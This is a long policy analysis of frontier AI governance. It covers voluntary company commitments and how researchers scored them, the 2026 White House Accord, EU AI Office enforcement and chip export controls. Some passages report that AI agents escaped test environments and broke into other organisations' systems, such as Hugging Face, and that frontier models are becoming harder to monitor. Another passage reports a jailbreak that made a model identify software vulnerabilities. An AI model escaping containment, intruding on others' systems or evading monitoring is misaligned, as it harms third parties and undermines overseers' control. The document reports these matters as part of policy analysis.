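Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, highlighted the boldest clause, in which the companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains the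 change.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary commitment that fills in the detail of the AI Act's broad but binding duties for these models. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that refuse must show it another way. Signatories with the most capable models must give the AI Office a safety framework, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

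### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the documents that each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point on a question only if these documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

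OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. It earned full marks for red-teaming (three points), sharing information (four), rewarding people who report flaws (two) and watermarking (four). It got two points out of three for protecting model weights, because the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. It also got five out of seven for public reporting, three out of four for research on harms to society, and two out of three for applying AI to society's greatest challenges. The average company scored 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

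The method is transparent, but it treats every question as equally important. The researchers judged that none of the sixteen companies did enough to help citizens understand AI, and this failure lowered a company's score as much as having no means of catching an employee who steals a model. The method also gave full marks for watermarking to the eight companies that made no image or audio models, adding 13 percentage points to each of their scores.

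Among the commitments that bear on catastrophic risk, companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Ten or eleven of the sixteen got no points; the count is unclear because Palantir has a zero in the paper's text but full marks in its table of scores. A low score doesn't prove that security was poor, since publishing detailed descriptions of defences would help thieves. But three companies had published enough to earn two points out of three, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

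The companies sometimes claimed more credit than Wang and colleagues gave them. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted that material under public reporting. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not say that it covered its AI systems. The White House had not set up a procedure for settling such disagreements or for checking on the companies.

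Companies could score perfectly on a promise without it having changed what they did. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* makes the same point about the promises as a whole.

### Scoring the Seoul promises

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it called for a specific document by a set date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions a civil-society tracker that appeared after the 10 February 2025 deadline. METR has kept a longer-running list, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025 four more companies had joined the original sixteen and twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*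 names six that had published nothing, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

A company could also meet the deadline with a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

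These scores are very low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. Nuclear engineers have had decades to work out how to measure their risks, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They work for SaferAI, which also helped G42 of Abu Dhabi, the company that came third of the twelve, to write its framework.

No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several measured their own risks against what competitors were doing, so if every company became a little more reckless, none would break its own rules. It was often unclear who could stop a release.

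Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not tell whether companies followed them. A company could have excellent safeguards that its framework barely described, or it could ignore a good policy it had published. It could also set a threshold so high that no model would reach it until it was too late. Outside researchers would have needed access to internal records and staff to detect any of this, and none had it.

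### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than promises. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to the protection of whistleblowers. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

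Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. None of the nine companies scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI at least as capable as humans. Fortune (2025) had reported similar results from the previous edition in December. Since then, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from a C+ to a C, and xAI's from a D to an F.

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. But it does not grade the companies itself, and it publishes the evidence. It concedes that it has to take the companies' official reports as true.

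| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, to end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: Seoul framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
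| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The same companies score much higher in the first column than in the second because the questions differ. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done anything that counted as keeping a vague promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether its plans would satisfy a safety engineer. A government that gets a promise like those made in 2023 can therefore expect the leading companies to keep most of it, but that may still fall far short of making AI safe.

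### Late reports and a dropped pledge

Companies have broken or bent their promises most visibly when they released new models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and took about three weeks to publish a safety report. It said the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google denied it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying none was needed because the model was not at the frontier.

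The case against xAI is clearer. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a report, although its draft framework committed it to share the results of its evaluations. An adviser to the company replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a report followed in August. xAI also finished its framework that month, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4 scored above those thresholds on cyber tests.

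Google relied on the meaning of "release", and OpenAI on the meaning of "frontier". A statute would also need definitions, but a judge could decide what they meant, whereas a company decides for itself what its promise means.

Anthropic's reversal matters more, because it concerned what a company would do if a model were too dangerous. Its May 2025 policy still described "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge had some effect while it lasted. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

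Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The company would consider delaying a dangerous model mainly when it had a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and it complained that governments had moved slowly. These are serious arguments, and supporters of regulation make the same one about competition. But the argument about competition was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and took credit for it.

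The change also fits badly with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments require when a company changes its approach. But the clause about not deploying a model "at all" has no exception for a company whose competitors are ahead.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify, but neither offered to pause first.

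These pledges weakened as models became more dangerous, which is when they were supposed to matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had established a durable alternative. This seems true of the pledges to stop, but other commitments grew stronger over the same period. For example, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models it uses only internally.

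### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text fills a single page. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems.
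- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord sets no penalties for a company that ignores all four promises, and it puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they should test. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

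The Accord has stronger checks than the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Those promises did not require companies to hire an auditor, and the Accord's wording also covers models in training. But the Accord is weaker on openness, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, show them to the government, or hold back a model that fails.

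Some signatories would have to change a lot to comply. When Stelling and colleagues read the 2025 frameworks, OpenAI already had a board committee that could reverse a decision on safety, and Anthropic planned roughly annual outside reviews, though only of whether it had followed its procedures. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI scored 10% or less for oversight by a board committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post reprinted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and it could be one for Meta, given its low score.

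The Accord originally had no deadlines, but officials announced some when they met the companies on 3 December (SpaceX attended for xAI). CNA reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

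None of these dates had arrived by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept their promises. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but not whether the auditor saw anything important. Officials announced no date for a first audit report, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had examined a model.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Unlike a voluntary promise, a statute could give companies legal protection for agreeing to be careful.

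### A stage on the way to law, or a substitute for it?

Optimists see promises as early versions of laws. Companies find it hard to call a duty impossible when they have already claimed to be fulfilling it. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues, and three months after the first companies signed, Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory. California then made the safety frameworks promised at Seoul a legal requirement. Frameworks are also part of the EU's code, and Crowell & Moring finds many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act.

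However, the commitments that became law in the United States were mostly about documentation. California and New York both dropped their bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so neither state's law has an equivalent to the strongest clause of the Seoul text. The EU's code has one, but developers make the first judgement of whether their own models' risks are acceptable.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Lawyers would advise almost any company to do the same. Stelling and colleagues also say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

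Pessimists see promises as a way to avoid laws. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The Accord fits this reading well. Trump signed it amid mounting calls for regulation, which he opposed. The text suggests only that codifying the measures may make sense "over time".

It is hard to prove that a promise prevented a law, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the promise. Congress had passed no frontier safety law before July 2023 either. The dispute over pre-emption and the threat of a veto are enough to explain most of the delay since then.

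The US federal government obtained two of the four sets of promises and has no statute on frontier safety. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has no frontier law either. South Korea, the other host, has had a general AI law in force since January 2026, with some safety duties for the largest models. The other binding versions of the promises came mainly from the EU and three American states, California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers do seem to draw on the promises, but often in governments other than the ones that obtained them. The governments that obtained promises have more often relied on them in place of a law.

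Voluntary commitments also depend on who is in office. In November 2024, FedScoop asked the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments whether they would stand by them under Trump. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump never cancelled the commitments, and he had no need to when no official wanted to hold the companies to them.

The Accord will soon provide a better test. Its deadlines fall before and after the new Congress meets in early January, so members will be deciding whether to require audits just as six companies announce that they have hired auditors. If Congress writes the four layers into law, with penalties, the optimists will have their best example so far. The pessimists' case would be stronger if members cited the audits as a reason to wait, especially if the findings stayed private.

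## What regulators did with the powers they had

A company that breaks a promise to a government may lose some of its reputation, but one that breaks the EU's AI Act can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover if a regulator notices and acts. The regulator for frontier models, the AI Office, has only just started. Other agencies have longer records of enforcing rules on AI, though mostly against harms less severe than those people fear from frontier models.

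### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it has used them gently. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls informal talks with companies a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

The office sent its first formal letters, headed "Simple request for information", later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secured them, how they used outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under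 human direction’*, the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. Most of the letters, however, were about copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies because they had neither published the summaries the Act requires nor joined the informal talks.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems (a later section describes these incidents). Accounts differ on when the Commission asked specifically about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said it was in October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it was on 6 November. If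 her date is right, the Commission asked nearly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Virkkunen also told the reporters that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

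The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of early December, the AI Office had fined nobody under the rules for general-purpose models and had announced no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

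Four months is not long for a regulator, and formal proceedings would take much longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and the right to see the evidence. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If a case opened in January 2027 took as long, it would end in early 2029, when OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models in question several times.

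The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening any proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. The Commission can also demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors tried. It has not announced using any of these powers.

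### Thirty-eight people

Regulators need staff who can test frontier models to use those powers. Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people when enforcement began. A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026): 145 staff in the whole office, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

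For comparison, the FDA had 239 inspectors and chemists in 1937, when nearly all of them went looking for bottles of a single medicine. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch. If its 38 safety staff dealt with only ten developers, each developer would get nearly four of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models for this reason. The think tank Pour Demain thinks the office needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

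Regulators may struggle to fill technical posts even when they have the money for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over a million. Some people do accept the lower pay. The office had no lead scientific adviser when the article was published, but it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist from Oxford.

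### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Even a well-staffed office would have a legal problem with the incidents it is asking about, because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that he thinks the law's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He finds it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escaped by accident.

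A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said that the AI Office will not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, so the Act would apply to it.

If this is the Commission's whole position, it could punish a company after an escape but could not make the company secure the test beforehand. Punishment would be little use if the first serious escape were a catastrophe.

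The Commission may have better arguments under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the company's offence would be preparing poorly, and the Commission could act without waiting for a model to escape.

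The exemption also covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. If a developer was already selling a model in Europe when it escaped, it would be hard to argue that the test took place before the model reached the market.

A third argument concerns models that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, argues that a company puts an AI system into service when it uses the system itself, even if no customer ever does. The Act exempts models for scientific research, but the paper argues that this exemption covers only models that a company builds and uses solely for research. On that reading, a model that also wrote the company's commercial software would fall under the Act.

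No court has ruled on any of these readings. OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which might agree with Scannell. If it did, Europe's law would not cover some of the most worrying incidents of 2026, and legislators would have to amend it.

### Privacy and sexual images

Regulators have moved much faster against AI products when the harm was familiar. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information about their data, letting them object to its use in training,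 and adding an age check.

The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, 21 months after the order. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

This case gives optimists good evidence, because a national agency with no special AI law made the leading AI company change its product within a month. The temporary order was the part that worked, and the AI Office can impose similar interim measures. But the Italian officials needed to know only that a leak had happened and that the website didn't ask users their age. They did not have to test a model or predict what it might do.

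The reaction to Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, followed a similar course. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January.

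All of this relied on older powers, such as Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Act had no rule against such images at the time. European legislators then added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, which they were already negotiating. It began to apply on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. The ban's passage fits Kingdon's account of how laws pass, because the scandal arrived while a suitable bill was open for amendment.

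The case shows that the EU can legislate within a year when the victims are obvious and hardly anybody defends the product. The new ban also carries the heaviest penalty, a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to control the systemic risks of a frontier model.

### A hiring law in New York City

A regulator can also have a clear law and barely enforce it. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools to select job applicants have had to get the tools independently checked for racial and sex bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

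For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants.

The other 373 employers without an audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that largely take over a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with nothing on its website might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

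In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had received two complaints about such tools in two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about the tools went to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

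A hiring law is only indirect evidence about frontier AI. Thousands of employers might use a screening tool, whereas regulators already know who builds frontier models. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software rejected them, so they don't complain, while a serious failure of a frontier model would be more likely to make the news. A city agency that also polices shops and landlords' contractors may give algorithms little attention, whereas the AI Office works only on AI.

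Both laws are weakened by leaving much of the first judgement to the company. The researchers and campaigners whose open letter Uuk describes complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has at least tried to learn more from insiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for employees of AI companies to report violations. An engineer at a frontier developer is far more likely than a rejected job applicant to know that something is wrong.

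### Four years of chip controls

The longest-running binding measure aimed at frontier AI is the American requirement, in force since October 2022, that companies get a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Chips should be easier to control than software, because they are physical objects from a few manufacturers and training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

The US government has itself loosened the rule. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A Republican committee chairman released licensing records on 19 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including up to 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for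 Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies.

As of May, no chips had gone to China under these approvals, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending the H200 there. So the reversal may have made little practical difference so far, but the controls aren't the reason, because the department had already agreed to the sales.

Enforcement of the remaining rules has been patchy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. It found that the Commerce Department had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of smuggling them. The department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, four years after the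 first controls.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

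The department took no visible action for most of a year. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Less than four weeks later the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them without a licence. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the department to act when its own investigation had not, though investigators may have just found the evidence they needed.

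The administration made concessions to a large American company over China's access to AI chips, which is about as clear a national-security question as AI policy offers. The security motive, which the section on arguments treated as a reason for states to act quickly, did not prevent this. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a government would restrain a developer for safety reasons, because the controls are meant to slow a rival.

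### Why some regulators moved faster

| Case | Time from alarm to first restriction | Victims who knew they were victims | Power available | Foreign-policy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | 10 days | Yes, users whose data leaked | Privacy law with urgent orders | Low |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | About two weeks | Yes, women in the pictures | Existing power to block services | Low |
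| EU and Grok, 2026 | Investigation in about a month; new ban in about eleven | Yes | Platform law, then a new ban | Some |
| New York City and hiring tools | No public alarm | Rarely | Local law with small fines | None |
| US and Megaspeed | About a year after the case went to the Justice Department | No | Export-control law | High |
| EU and escaped agents, 2026 | None after nearly five months | Yes, but mostly companies | AI Act, in dispute | High |

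Every fast response in the table used an existing law. Having a law can't be the whole explanation, because New York City and the Commerce Department also had laws and did not respond quickly. Victims who knew what had happened to them also seem to matter, since they complain and journalists can interview them.

Some regulatory decisions need fewer staff than others. Indonesian officials could see from the pictures that Grok was undressing people, and a handful of them could have written the order to block it. To show that a developer underestimated the chance of its model escaping, officials would need to understand the model and the test at least as well as the developer did. Regulators therefore need more expertise to act on risks that have harmed few people so far than on harms that are already visible.

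Concern about foreign relations is the hardest factor to measure, because officials seldom admit to it. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions again. The Commission went ahead with the Google fine, so American anger does not always stop it. But that anger may make officials want a stronger case before they start, which takes time.

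The possible case against OpenAI and Anthropic shares almost no features with the cases in which regulators acted quickly. It involves a disputed law, a small technical staff, few sympathetic victims and an American president who objects to European fines. If the Commission still orders the two companies within the next few months to change how they test their models, that would be better evidence for the optimists than another new law.

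## When the US government took a frontier model offline

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the EU's AI Office could fine anyone, the US Commerce Department used existing law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models within hours. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models.

### A quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". Officials usually reserve that label for foreign threats, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street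 Institute, says the Pentagon had never before applied it to an American company. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The designation was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

### An order signed without a ceremony

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to support a few safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI".

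The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then called the ceremony off. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to America's lead over China.

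Accounts differ on whether the May draft, which the industry had stopped, would have made reviews mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review. Lennett quotes the draft, under which developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, and reports that, like the final order, it ruled out compulsory licensing. The draft scheme was therefore almost certainly voluntary, which would mean that some of the most powerful people in technology lobbied against a review that any company could have declined.

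Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework and a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework would cover. Companies that took part could help the government choose the "trusted partners" who would get a model next. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

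The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the test is classified. It also expected the voluntary framework to become difficult for companies to refuse. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

CAISI was already testing some models. Its predecessor had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and by June 2026 CAISI was also testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. It tested some with their safeguards removed, which shows what a model could do if somebody bypassed them. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that no published standard specified which test results should lead to which restrictions.

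### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and others helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

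Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

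At 5:21 on Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg's reporting).

The rule was about foreigners, but it led Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans too. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad. It would also have had to know the nationality of every user in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check this. The letter also covered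 Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was complying but disagreed. It said the letter had given no specific details of the danger and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It warned that recalling models over flaws this narrow would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It still thought governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in a statute.

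Sacks defended the order, saying that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that he saw the controls as a way to make the company fix the flaw, and that a Pentagon official, Kirsten Davies, also supported them. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had helped stop an order for voluntary testing.

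Some reports gave another reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this account relied on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody in government had raised it.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown led daily talks in Washington. Chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out of them, and people close to the talks told reporters that this had reduced friction (The Next Web, 2026).

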